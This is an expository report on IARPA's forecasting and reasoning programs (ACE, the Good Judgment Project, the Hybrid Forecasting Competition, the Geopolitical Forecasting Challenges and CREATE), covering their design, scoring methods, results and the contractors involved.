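# IARPA's CREATE Program and the Forecasting Tournaments: ACE, Good Judgment, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenges

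## IARPA's crowd-judgment programs: aims, dates and people

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other agencies. Between 2010 and 2020, IARPA funded a series of programs on how to get better judgments from many people than from one analyst or a small committee. The first, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), collected probability forecasts of world events. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) and two public prize contests, the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenges (GF Challenges), continued the work on forecasting. Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE) dealt with how well an analyst's report is reasoned, which is harder to score than a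 forecast.

| Program | Solicitation | Launch | End | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | June 2010 | 2011 | June 2015 | Which ways of collecting and combining many people's forecasts beat a plain average? |
| CREATE | February 2016 | February 2017 | February 2020 | Can crowds using structured techniques produce better-reasoned analysis? |
| HFC | September 2016 | August 2017 | May 2020 | Do people and machine models forecast better together than either does alone? |
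| First GF Challenge | None (open contest) | January 2018, with forecasting from March | September 2018 | Can hobbyists compete with funded research teams? |
| Second GF Challenge | None (open contest) | May 2019 | About eight months later, as planned | Can anyone beat the method that won ACE? |

Jason Matheny, who designed ACE, told Harbert in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him* that the program ran from June 2010 to June 2015. His start date is that of the call for proposals. IARPA's *HFC* and *CREATE* pages give the closing dates of the next two programs, both of which ended earlier than planned. HFC was to last four years and lasted nearly three. An archived IARPA page, *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*, gives a plan for CREATE of four and a half years from September 2016, in phases of 23, 17 and 14 months. CREATE closed in February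 2020, about when the second phase would have finished if work began on schedule, so the third probably never took place.

### How a program works

IARPA hires outside teams to do the research. A program manager, who serves for a limited term, first holds a Proposers' Day, an open briefing where possible bidders hear the plan, raise objections and look for partners. IARPA then issues a formal solicitation, called a Broad Agency Announcement, and bidders have some weeks to reply. Several teams win contracts to work on the same problem with the same numerical targets, and someone outside the teams measures whether they meet them. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, calls specific quantitative benchmarks a hallmark of all IARPA programs.

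Under IARPA's solicitation for ACE, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), contracts covered one year, with three further years at the government's option. IARPA told bidders that it would drop teams offering only minor improvements. The sums were large for social science. George Mason University (2011) announced an ACE award of $2.2 million, which would grow to nearly $8.2 million if IARPA kept the team for all four years.

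Each team had to recruit hundreds or thousands of its own forecasters and keep them out of the other teams' studies. IARPA sent every team the same questions, about a hundred a year, and let the teams choose how to collect and combine the answers. A government test team recruited a separate crowd as the control group. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page lists five lead contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The eventual winner, the Good Judgment Project of Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, was probably the Berkeley entry, since Tetlock taught at Berkeley before he moved to Pennsylvania.

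### ACE: two minutes and a couple of lines

Matheny (2010), in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, presented the plan to bidders on 19 May 2010. The benchmark was an "unweighted linear opinion pool", which is the plain average of everyone's probabilities. Matheny reported that plain averages and ordinary prediction markets had proved hard to beat in published research. His targets were an improvement over the average of 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and 65 percent in the fourth. In a fifth year, the teams would have had to achieve at least 65 percent with intelligence analysts making the forecasts, some of them on classified questions.

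He also ruled out any method that took a forecaster more than two minutes per judgment. Forecasters were to give their reasons, with links to evidence, in "no more than a couple of lines of text". Six weeks later, the solicitation cut the program to four years, lowered the last target to "50+" and allowed "a few minutes" per judgment, but kept the limit on the length of forecasters' reasons.

These limits make sense for a system that busy analysts would use voluntarily, in between other work. They also meant that ACE could learn little about reasoning. Matheny did want forecasters' reasons, and he asked for displays linking them to clusters of opinion and to outlying forecasts, so that readers could see why some people disagreed. But the targets for collecting and combining forecasts concerned only accuracy, so a forecast helped or hurt the team regardless of how good the argument behind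 it was.

The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which Matheny's slides call the mean quadratic score. Take the probability a forecaster gave to each possible answer, subtract 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others, square the differences and add them up. For *N* questions with *C* possible answers each, Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues (2012), in *The Intelligence Game*, write it as

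BS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*f*ᵢⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ)²

where *f*ᵢⱼ is the probability given to answer *j* of question *i*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer came true and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer gets 2, and fifty-fifty on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5. ACE averaged the score over every day a question was open, so a team gained by being right early.

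Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers' Day*, told bidders for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition that ACE had reached a Brier score of about 0.15, which corresponds to giving 72 percent on average to events that happen and 28 percent to events that don't. A constant 72 percent would score two times 0.28 squared, or 0.157. The translation is rough because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Someone who gives 94 percent to half of the events that happen and 50 percent to the other half also averages 72 percent, but scores about 0.25.

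A second convention causes confusion because many authors count only the "yes" term of a yes-or-no question, which halves every score. The worst possible score becomes 1, a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.25, and Goldstein's example scores about 0.08. Percentage improvements on such questions are the same under both conventions, so the choice does not affect ACE's targets.

### CREATE: the reasons as well as the number

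In the month ACE ended, Steven Rieber's *CREATE Proposers' Day* (2015) set out a program to address what ACE had not. Rieber started from the premise that intelligence analysts had been writing their arguments as prose, in much the same way, for over sixty years, and that prose can hide how the parts of an argument fit together. He quoted the commission that examined the failure of US intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which had found that analysts struggled to state their assumptions and explain their logic.

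Set procedures for laying out an argument already existed. The trade calls them structured analytic techniques, and Rieber showed bidders three:

- An argument map is a diagram with the main claim at the top and the reasons for and against it on branches below, so that a reader can see which reason rests on which assumption.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses is a table. The rival explanations head the columns, the pieces of evidence label the rows, and the analyst marks in each cell whether that evidence fits that explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well cannot help to choose between them.
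- A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities behind each one. When the user enters a new fact, software works out how far every other probability should move.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), a paper from one of the CREATE teams, includes a training problem that illustrates what a Bayesian network does. An Olympic swimmer fails a drug test. Few athletes cheat, so before the test the network gives a competitor a 2.33 percent chance of having cheated. A first positive sample raises the probability for the swimmer to 32.41 percent, and a second raises it to 95.79 percent. Her doctor then confirms that she took a permitted medicine known to trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49.24 percent. Most people find it hard to get that last step right unaided, because the new information is about the medicine and not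 directly about cheating.

Rieber's own example was the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war. American intelligence judged that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium; investigators concluded after the invasion that they were for rockets. On his mock-up of a CREATE screen, the question is what Iraq intends to use the tubes for, and the answers are conventional rockets (45 percent), centrifuges (45 percent) and something else (10 percent). Below them is a piece of evidence: the tubes are of an alloy known as 7075-T6. The evidence points to centrifuges only on the assumption that this alloy is unsuitable for rockets. Attached to the assumption is an objection, that 15 other countries, including Iraq, had used the alloy for rockets. (The odd wording is the slide's.)

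All three techniques would expose the weak point, because each requires the analyst to write the assumption down where a colleague can challenge it. On an argument map, the objection appears directly under the assumption it attacks. In a table of competing hypotheses, the alloy fits both main hypotheses, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. For a Bayesian network, the analyst must estimate how much likelier the alloy would be if the tubes were for centrifuges. If an analyst starts from Rieber's percentages and judges the alloy twice as likely for centrifuges as under either alternative, the probability of centrifuges rises from 45 to 62 percent. If the analyst judges it no likelier, the probability stays at 45 percent.

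Rieber told the bidders that analysts seldom used such tools because they take too long. He proposed sharing the work among a crowd, with each person adding evidence or objections where they could. He compared this approach with existing methods on a chart with two axes, one for producing clear and accurate probabilities and the other for identifying assumptions and objections. He placed ACE high on the first axis and low on the second, and CREATE high on both.

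Rieber's own review of the research showed that the evidence behind this ambition was thin. Studies had found that analysis of competing hypotheses had mixed effects on confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Some studies had found that learning to draw argument maps improved critical thinking. Hardly anyone had tried to apply the wisdom of crowds to arguments. ACE had started with stronger evidence. Matheny could cite research in which combined forecasts consistently beat those of individuals and small groups, so he only had to ask how much larger the gain could be.

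The plan for testing CREATE still drew a good deal from ACE. Rieber announced a multi-year "Argumentation Tournament" in which teams would work on real and possibly invented problems, each with two or more competing answers. Some of the real problems, perhaps all, would be forecasting questions. The likely criteria were forecast accuracy, perhaps measured by Brier score, then the quality of the reasoning, and then how easy the system was to use. Because no event can settle how good an argument is, independent raters would grade each one against a written guide. The comparison groups would use an established technique or none. In June 2015 the plan was to score forecasts and arguments together, but Rieber warned that the design was unfinished and might change.

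### HFC and the prize contests: more accuracy

IARPA was planning HFC at the same time. Seth Goldstein briefed its bidders on 3 February 2016, thirteen days before the CREATE solicitation came out. Like Rieber, he presented ACE as the state of the art in human forecasting, but he described a different direction for HFC than CREATE had taken. HFC would probably keep accuracy as its main measure and would add statistical models that forecast unrest or economic figures from news feeds and archives. It excluded methods that only combined human forecasts, as ACE's had. It also excluded models with no people involved and simple averages of human and machine forecasts.

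Goldstein wanted a sensible division of labor between people and models. One kind of hybrid might send questions about leadership changes in autocracies to a model and those about partial democracies to human experts; another might blend the two forecasts on every question. He planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to decide where to use human attention. The benchmark was a crowd run as in ACE. In the later years, forecasters from a central pool would be assigned at random to try out the teams' systems.

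IARPA announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) on 18 August 2017 (IARPA, 2017). Intelligence Community News reported in *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* that three teams had won contracts, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California. IARPA's HFC page now lists only the last two.

The first GF Challenge ran alongside HFC. Matheny had told Harbert that he wanted more such contests because people with good ideas might be working in their basements without knowing how to bid for a federal contract. The challenge offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants the same stream of human forecasts that the HFC teams received, according to ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018). The two groups worked on largely the same questions.

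Under the rules in HeroX's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, entrants competed against a baseline that the organizers built with a method that had performed well in ACE. The method averaged the most recent forecasts on a question, giving more weight to people who had been accurate, who updated often and who had completed a short training course. It then pushed the average toward 0 or 1, on the reasoning that averages tend to be too cautious. Each day entrants gained or lost the difference between the baseline's Brier score and their own. The overall winner could earn a $40,000 bonus only by beating both this baseline and the best HFC team.

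On 3 May 2019, IARPA announced a second contest with a larger purse of $250,000, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches geopolitical forecasting challenge*. Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) described it as an attempt to outdo the Pennsylvania team. Contestants could see IARPA's data on the winning method and use any approach, with or without a computer. The questions included how many missile tests North Korea would carry out that August.

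### Shared staff and contractors

Matheny is one of three people who connect these programs on the government's side. When ODNI announced on 3 August 2015 that he would be director of IARPA, it credited him with conceiving and managing ACE (ODNI, 2015). He therefore headed the agency when it issued the solicitations for CREATE and HFC, and he had told Harbert that ACE was a template for several other IARPA tournaments.

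Rieber ran ACE before he ran CREATE. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Seminar* notice for his Harvard talk on Monday, 3 November (the weekday implies 2014) gives his title as ACE program manager, and the government's case study of ACE lists him as its contact. His earlier career helps explain the turn toward reasoning. He had a doctorate in philosophy from Princeton and had been a professor at Georgia State University. At ODNI, he had worked in the group responsible for analytic standards, where he led development of a standardized test of critical thinking for intelligence analysts.

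Goldstein also worked on ACE, providing technical support as a contractor before he joined IARPA as a manager, according to the agency's 2019 biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein*. He then ran HFC and both GF Challenges.

Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, is the clearest link between the programs' contractors. ODNI's *To Improve Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (2017) announced CREATE's four research teams, from George Mason, Syracuse, Monash and Melbourne universities, and named the company and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as joint testers of their systems. Six months later, Good Judgment Inc. had the same role in HFC, with the MITRE Corporation and Cultivate Labs. Of these testers, IARPA's current pages list only Johns Hopkins for CREATE and only MITRE for HFC, so they don't show the connection.

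Two researchers from CREATE's Australian teams had worked in ACE. George Mason's ACE team, DAGGRE, partnered with a risk analysis center at the University of Melbourne, which ran small forecasting groups for it. Mark Burgman of that center and Steven Mascaro of the Melbourne firm Bayesian Intelligence both helped write the 2012 paper on those groups. Burgman also co-wrote the Melbourne team's CREATE paper, *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), and Mascaro co-wrote the Monash team's paper on BARD.

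The forecasting groups of Wintle and colleagues used a version of the Delphi procedure, in which people first answer privately, then see and discuss one another's answers, then answer again. BARD adopted a similar procedure for groups building Bayesian networks, requiring each analyst to produce a model alone before seeing anyone else's.

George Mason University held contracts in both ACE and CREATE, but no researcher appears in both of its announcements. Charles Twardy and Kathryn Laskey, of the university's center for military command and intelligence systems, led the ACE work. The $7.4 million CREATE contract went to Gheorghe Tecuci, Mihai Boicu and Dorin Marcu of the Learning Agents Center, according to the university. They were building Co-Arg, which *Co-Arg* (2018) describes as a software assistant that combines an analyst's expertise with automated reasoning and the views of a crowd.

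## Forecasting tournaments scored against real events

ACE's first tournament opened in September 2011. IARPA chose the questions, so no team could pick ones that suited its methods. One question was whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011, and another was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The first two seasons had 199 questions, which stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Each team submitted its combined forecasts daily to be scored against the control crowd.

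*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the five competitors as university-based groups, although companies held some of the lead contracts. The Good Judgment Project won every year. After two years, its gain over the control crowd was larger than the other four teams' gains combined, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Some of that lead may have come from its volunteers' commitment. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people. Many of Good Judgment's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week on it, for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. The ranking of the teams therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from good methods rather than a devoted crowd, and the experiments that the project ran within its own crowd are more informative.

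### Training, teams and superforecasters

In the first season, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. Some people learned to reason with probabilities, some learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and some had no training. Some worked alone, some also worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of about 15. The probability course taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates when they had them, and watch for wishful thinking. Team members shared news articles and criticized one another's reasoning.

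Probability training and teamwork did best, so the project kept those two for the second season and dropped the rest. The one-hour training course produced a gain of about 10 percent, according to the government's case study. Teams seem to have helped more, and their advantage appeared in all four years, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

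The project also took the top 2 percent of forecasters at the end of each season, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. They stayed accurate year after year, which is good evidence of skill, because if they had been lucky, their scores should have drifted back toward the average. It is weaker evidence that the elite teams improved accuracy, because the superforecasters were both better forecasters and had better teammates. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 10 percent made the forecasts significantly less accurate, so their precision was also useful.

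Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, concluded that training and teams improved people's forecasting. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* challenges that conclusion. It reanalyzes the tournament data with item response theory, which estimates a person's underlying ability from the pattern of their answers. The results did not fit the original interpretation once the analysis allowed for "method variance", differences in scores caused by how the tournament measured people.

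That could happen because volunteers chose which questions to answer and when. In the two-year data, team members answered somewhat fewer questions than people working alone and spent longer on each. Comparing people only with others on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a forecast entered a week before the deadline is still easier than one entered two months before. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams just got better people, but it doesn't show whether team members judged better or made their forecasts at easier times.

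### Who forecast well

The 2015 paper covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on those 199 events. It includes only people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. Of these, 83 percent were male, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. The paper leaves out the superforecasters, though including them did not change the results.

These volunteers averaged a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gives every possible answer the same probability. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent on three days out of four. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between the two groups persisted through the remaining questions and averaged about half a standard deviation.

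The table gives each trait's correlation with the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. A negative correlation means that forecasters with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

| Predictor | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Score on an abstract pattern test | −0.23 |
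| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Together, the main predictors had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so they account for about 40 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. Traits that a recruiter could test in advance had a multiple correlation of only 0.31 and were less useful than observing how people worked.

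The large figure for updating needs some care, because people who revise a forecast have later news, which makes the question easier. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, so the data don't show that frequent updaters were better judges at the start. People's ratings of themselves as "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, or "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one, did not significantly predict accuracy, although Tetlock's earlier work had found that foxes were less overconfident.

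### How the algorithm combined forecasts

The project's best formula works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4. For forecasters with probabilities *p*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, the combined odds are

*O* = [ Πᵢ ( *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) )^*w*ᵢ ]^*a*

and the final probability is *O* / (1 + *O*). The weights are higher for people with a good record or who put in more effort, and they shrink as a forecast gets older. The project estimated the exponent *a* from data. An exponent above 1 pushes the result toward 0 or 1, and an exponent below 1 pulls it back toward 50 percent.

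Suppose three people give an event 80, 70 and 40 percent. The plain average is 63 percent. Now let their records earn them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their odds are 4, 2.33 and 0.67; raised to those weights, they become 2, 1.29 and 0.92, which multiply to 2.38, or 70 percent. With an exponent of 2 the odds become 5.66, and the final forecast is 85 percent. (These weights and the exponent are invented. The case study mentions an average of 70 percent being pushed to 90, which would take an exponent of about 2.6.)

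If the event happens, the pushed forecast has a better Brier score than the plain average, 0.05 compared with 0.27. If it doesn't, the pushed forecast has a worse score, 1.44 compared with 0.80. Going from 70 to 85 percent improves the average score only if events that the weighted crowd puts at 70 percent happen more than about 78 percent of the time.

Algorithms that push a group's average forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent can improve it, because each forecaster usually has only some of the relevant information and hedges to allow for the rest. When several people lean the same way for different reasons, the group has more evidence than any one of them, but averaging their forecasts preserves the hedging. This argument is weaker for people who have already shared what they know, which may be why Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two managers at Good Judgment Inc., report that such algorithms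 have generally done little to improve superforecasters' forecasts.

The project also tested its surveys against prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) found that the market beat the plain average of survey forecasts in both seasons they examined. Surveys of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better track records, and recalibrated the result. The surveys' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

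### What "70 percent better" and "30 percent better" mean

IARPA's target was an improvement of more than 50 percent over the control crowd, and the later result in the case study was more than 70 percent. In their 2019 chapter, the project's leaders give a lower figure, up to 60 percent better than the plain average in a control group. Neither account explains the gap, which could come from different seasons or control groups.

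All these percentages are cuts in the Brier score, which squares forecast errors, so they sound larger than the improvement in the forecasts themselves. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gives the right answer 60 percent can cut their score by 70 percent by giving it 78 percent instead. That is a real improvement, but it still leaves plenty of doubt about any single event.

The best-known figure instead uses intelligence analysts as the benchmark. On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts. People usually trace the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, who compared forecasts on 139 questions from the 2013–14 season. The intelligence community's internal prediction market scored about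 0.23 and the project's best method about 0.15, a difference of 34.7 percent. Ignatius cannot have had the finished result, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when he wrote.

The two systems in the study differed in method as well as members. The project's entry was an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which weighted and combined forecasts from ordinary participants and superforecasters, then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The analysts' entry was a market price. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. Much of the gap therefore probably came from the algorithm. Running the same algorithm on analysts' survey forecasts would test this, but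 Goldstein's comparison did not include any.

The reviewers' original post mistakenly described the winning side as superforecasters, as had a 2017 paper by Mellers and others. The reviewers corrected the post after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

The analysts in the market were not typical either. They had volunteered, and Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell* that such a market may attract the analysts who are better at forecasting. That would make the project's win more impressive. But outsiders don't know whether the analysts answered questions in their own fields or whether, for example, an Africa specialist was forecasting the price of the ruble.

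The scoring may also have helped the project a little. A question closes as soon as the event happens, and the score is an average over the days it was open. For example, a treaty might have a 10 percent chance of being signed on the first day of a ten-day question and no chance afterward. If it is signed, the first day's forecast determines the whole score; if not, that forecast counts for only a tenth of it. The best first-day forecast under this rule is therefore 53 percent, though the true chance is 10 percent. Researchers have noted that the project's survey forecasters had this incentive to exaggerate, while traders in the two markets earned points under a different rule. The size of the effect is unknown, and few real questions are as lopsided as this example.

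What remains is still interesting. A crowd without clearances, combined by a good algorithm, beat the forecasting market that the agencies were then running.

### HFC: adding machine forecasts

In ACE, algorithms mostly combined people's forecasts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because its data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to find. HFC tested how much models could help anyway. The fullest account comes from the University of Southern California's team. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial of the team's system, SAGE, which ran from April to November 2019 with 1,085 users and 398 questions.

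Of these users, 547 worked on SAGE. The team randomly assigned them to three versions of the site:

- One showed charts of past data, such as an oil price over time.
- Another added a forecast from a standard statistical model that extends a series from its own past values.
- The last let users change the model and its settings, which they rarely did.

The charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The other 538 users were the control group and used a separate site with neither charts nor model forecasts. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so they were quite unlike ACE's enthusiasts.

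SAGE then combined the two kinds of forecast. Its algorithm kept the most recent 40 percent of human forecasts on a question and gave more weight to people who had been accurate, who updated often in small steps, and who wrote longer reasons with more sources. In the best-performing version, a model's forecast had the same weight as those of eight average people on questions with a data series, and four on the rest. The model therefore supplied half of the result on a data question if eight average people had answered it, and a sixth if 40 had.

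The best SAGE method scored 0.3065, a 9.8 percent improvement on the best control method's 0.3398. The effect size was small, at 0.126. This improvement is probably the source of the 10 percent gain over baseline reported in IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, which doesn't name the system.

The machines contributed less to this gain than the headline result suggests. SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own users, so it drew on about twice as many people. In a later analysis, the team found that its method of combining human forecasts, applied to both groups together, produced about 97 percent of the advantage, and adding the models' own forecasts at the end produced the other 3 percent. The models could also have helped earlier by improving the forecasts that SAGE's users entered. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined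 forecasts of users who had seen model forecasts were about 6 percent better than those of users who hadn't. None of the separate steps made a statistically significant difference by itself.

The average control user, who had no charts or models, scored slightly better than the average user of any SAGE version. Only skilled forecasters gained from seeing a model's forecast. Benjamin and colleagues call the improvements modest and put more weight on the models' usefulness at scale. When they randomly deleted human forecasts to imitate a crowd spread over many more questions, accuracy fell less with the models than without them. This seems the stronger case for a hybrid, since agencies have more questions than forecasters.

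The forecasting systems of 2019 are also a poor guide to today's. SAGE mostly used simple extrapolation, and more complex methods did worse because there were too few settled questions to train them on. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built on large language models whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard academic test. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market.

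### The GF Challenges

Entrants in the GF Challenges received a stream of human forecasts that showed each person's answers separately, with names removed. In the first contest they also got the combined forecast that served as the baseline. Entrants could add any other data they had the right to use. IARPA let each entrant run up to 25 methods at once and counted the best one, so an entrant's result could partly reflect luck.

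The first contest had 165 questions. To win a prize, an entrant had to attempt at least 70 percent of them and beat the baseline on more than half of those. A week before the end, IARPA conceded that it had set "an extremely high bar" and added smaller prizes in case fewer than five entrants qualified.

DigitalDelphi, a team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which was one of CREATE's testers, won first place. APL reported 16 rival teams, though 820 had signed up. BEEFERS came second, followed by Catskills Research Company, truthLover and SISLers.

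Yet IARPA listed "no winner" for the Ultimate Forecaster prize, the $40,000 bonus for an overall winner who also beat the baseline and the best HFC team, and gave neither scores nor a reason. There are two likely explanations. Overall rank was based on total points across every day of every question, so long questions counted for more, while the comparison with HFC weighted all questions equally. DigitalDelphi could therefore have won overall without beating the best HFC team. Or its score may not have mattered, because the rules barred university laboratories affiliated with the Defense Department, such as the Johns Hopkins laboratory, from receiving prize money.

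BEEFERS won the Star Forecaster bonus, which set the same two tests for second through fifth place, so at least one outside entrant did better than the funded researchers, by an unknown margin. IARPA did not explain how in its announcement. One of the few public descriptions of an entrant's method is EPFL's *PhD students win the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge* (2018), about a Swiss university team that won the category for European economics and finance. The team combined the crowd's forecasts using weights that changed over time.

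The second contest scored 304 questions. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* gives the winners' payments but not their scores. The payments are enough to work out roughly how well they did. Bonus money came in shares, with one share for beating the baseline by at least 5 percent, two for 10, three for 15 and four for 20. Taking away the fixed prizes leaves $120,000, which divides into 13 equal shares:

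| Place | Entrant | Total payment | Bonus shares | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cassandre | $69,923 | 4 | 20 percent or more |
| 2 | datscilly | $49,692 | 3 | 15 to 20 percent |
| 3 | michalbod | $42,692 | 3 | 15 to 20 percent |
| 4 | Ckar | $28,462 | 2 | 10 to 15 percent |
| 5 | EagleWings | $16,731 | 1 | 5 to 10 percent |

The methods that came out of ACE therefore didn't get everything they could from a crowd's forecasts. But all five started from the crowd's forecasts, so their results don't show that the crowd is unnecessary.

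### Accurate forecasts and sound reasons

All of these contests measured accuracy on questions that closed within months and had clear rules for deciding the answer. The evidence on such questions is strong, because luck has little effect on results averaged over hundreds of outcomes. It is much weaker for slow developments and for questions nobody can phrase precisely. The Brier score also penalizes a missed war and a false alarm equally, although governments do not consider them equally serious.

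A score also cannot show whether a correct forecast came from a sound argument or a bad one. In the case of the aluminum tubes, one analyst might have put the probability that they were for rockets at 90 percent because he knew that other countries made rockets from the same alloy, and another because he distrusted the White House. Both would have scored 0.02. The analyst with better reasons should score better over many questions, but an official reading one report needs to know whether its reasoning is sound.

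Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, hoped that tournaments would improve the quality of debate as well as accuracy. The contests collected a lot of material that could have helped improve debate, including team discussions and written reasons. SAGE gave extra weight to people who wrote longer reasons and cited more sources, because they tended to forecast better. This weighting did not require anyone to check whether the reasons were good.

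## CREATE's experiments on the quality of reasoning

Written reports can't be averaged the way probabilities can, so each of CREATE's four teams needed another way to get one well-argued answer from many people. Rieber told GCN (2017) that IARPA was backing different approaches because "we don't know at this point what will work."

Computerworld reported funding of up to $19 million for Melbourne and $14 million for Monash over four and a half years, and Syracuse University announced a contract of $11.5 million. George Mason's $7.4 million brings the total to about $52 million. IARPA probably spent much less, since it did not keep all four teams to the end. A later Syracuse page, *The TRACE Project*, gives the value of the university's contract as $5.2 million.

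### Four ways to combine people's reasoning

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams using Melbourne's system, SWARM, choose among rival drafts. Each user writes a report giving an answer and the reasoning behind it. Users comment on one another's reports, revise their own, and rate the others from 0 to 100. The report with the highest average rating becomes the team's draft, which the members edit and submit. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, teams had 5 to 50 members. A small core wrote full analyses while the rest reviewed drafts, found sources or edited.

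Tim van Gelder, one of the team's leaders, told GCN that the aim was a well-reasoned analysis, not consensus, and that the method "requires ongoing disagreement." He also hoped to profile each user's strengths and assemble "super-teams." The Good Judgment Project did something similar with its superforecasters, but it could choose people by how accurately they had forecast real events.

Monash's BARD stayed closest to the Delphi procedure. Its users, who were anonymous to one another, went through six steps: study the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, enter the probabilities, test the network on different scenarios, and write the report. At every step, each person had to answer alone before seeing the others' answers. In a traditional Delphi exercise, a facilitator summarizes the answers between fixed rounds. BARD dropped the rounds so that people could work at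 their own pace, which meant that users saw each other's answers directly. The Monash team accepted that this might bring back some of the social pressure that Delphi is meant to prevent. At the end, the facilitator merged the group's work or chose the best report, and the software drafted some of the text from the network.

Syracuse's TRACE required much less of its users. *TRACE* (Xia, Østerlund and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen with a report template in the middle, the source documents on one side and a set of optional tools on the other. Users could, for example, label passages as evidence or assumptions and rate each source for relevance and credibility. They were supposed to work together without having to coordinate, like ants following scent trails to food. Each user would see the labels and ratings that others had left and could borrow the useful ones, and each borrowing would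 count as a vote. Much of this was still a plan in 2019.

In George Mason's Co-Arg, team members first worked together in a tool called Argupedia, where they proposed possible answers, voted on how to word them, sketched an argument for each, and rated the credibility of the evidence. Each member then worked alone in a second tool, Cogent, to turn the sketch into a formal tree of claims and evidence and to write a report. Some early testers had complained that whoever arrived first framed the question for everyone else, so the developers told users to think about the problem alone before joining in.

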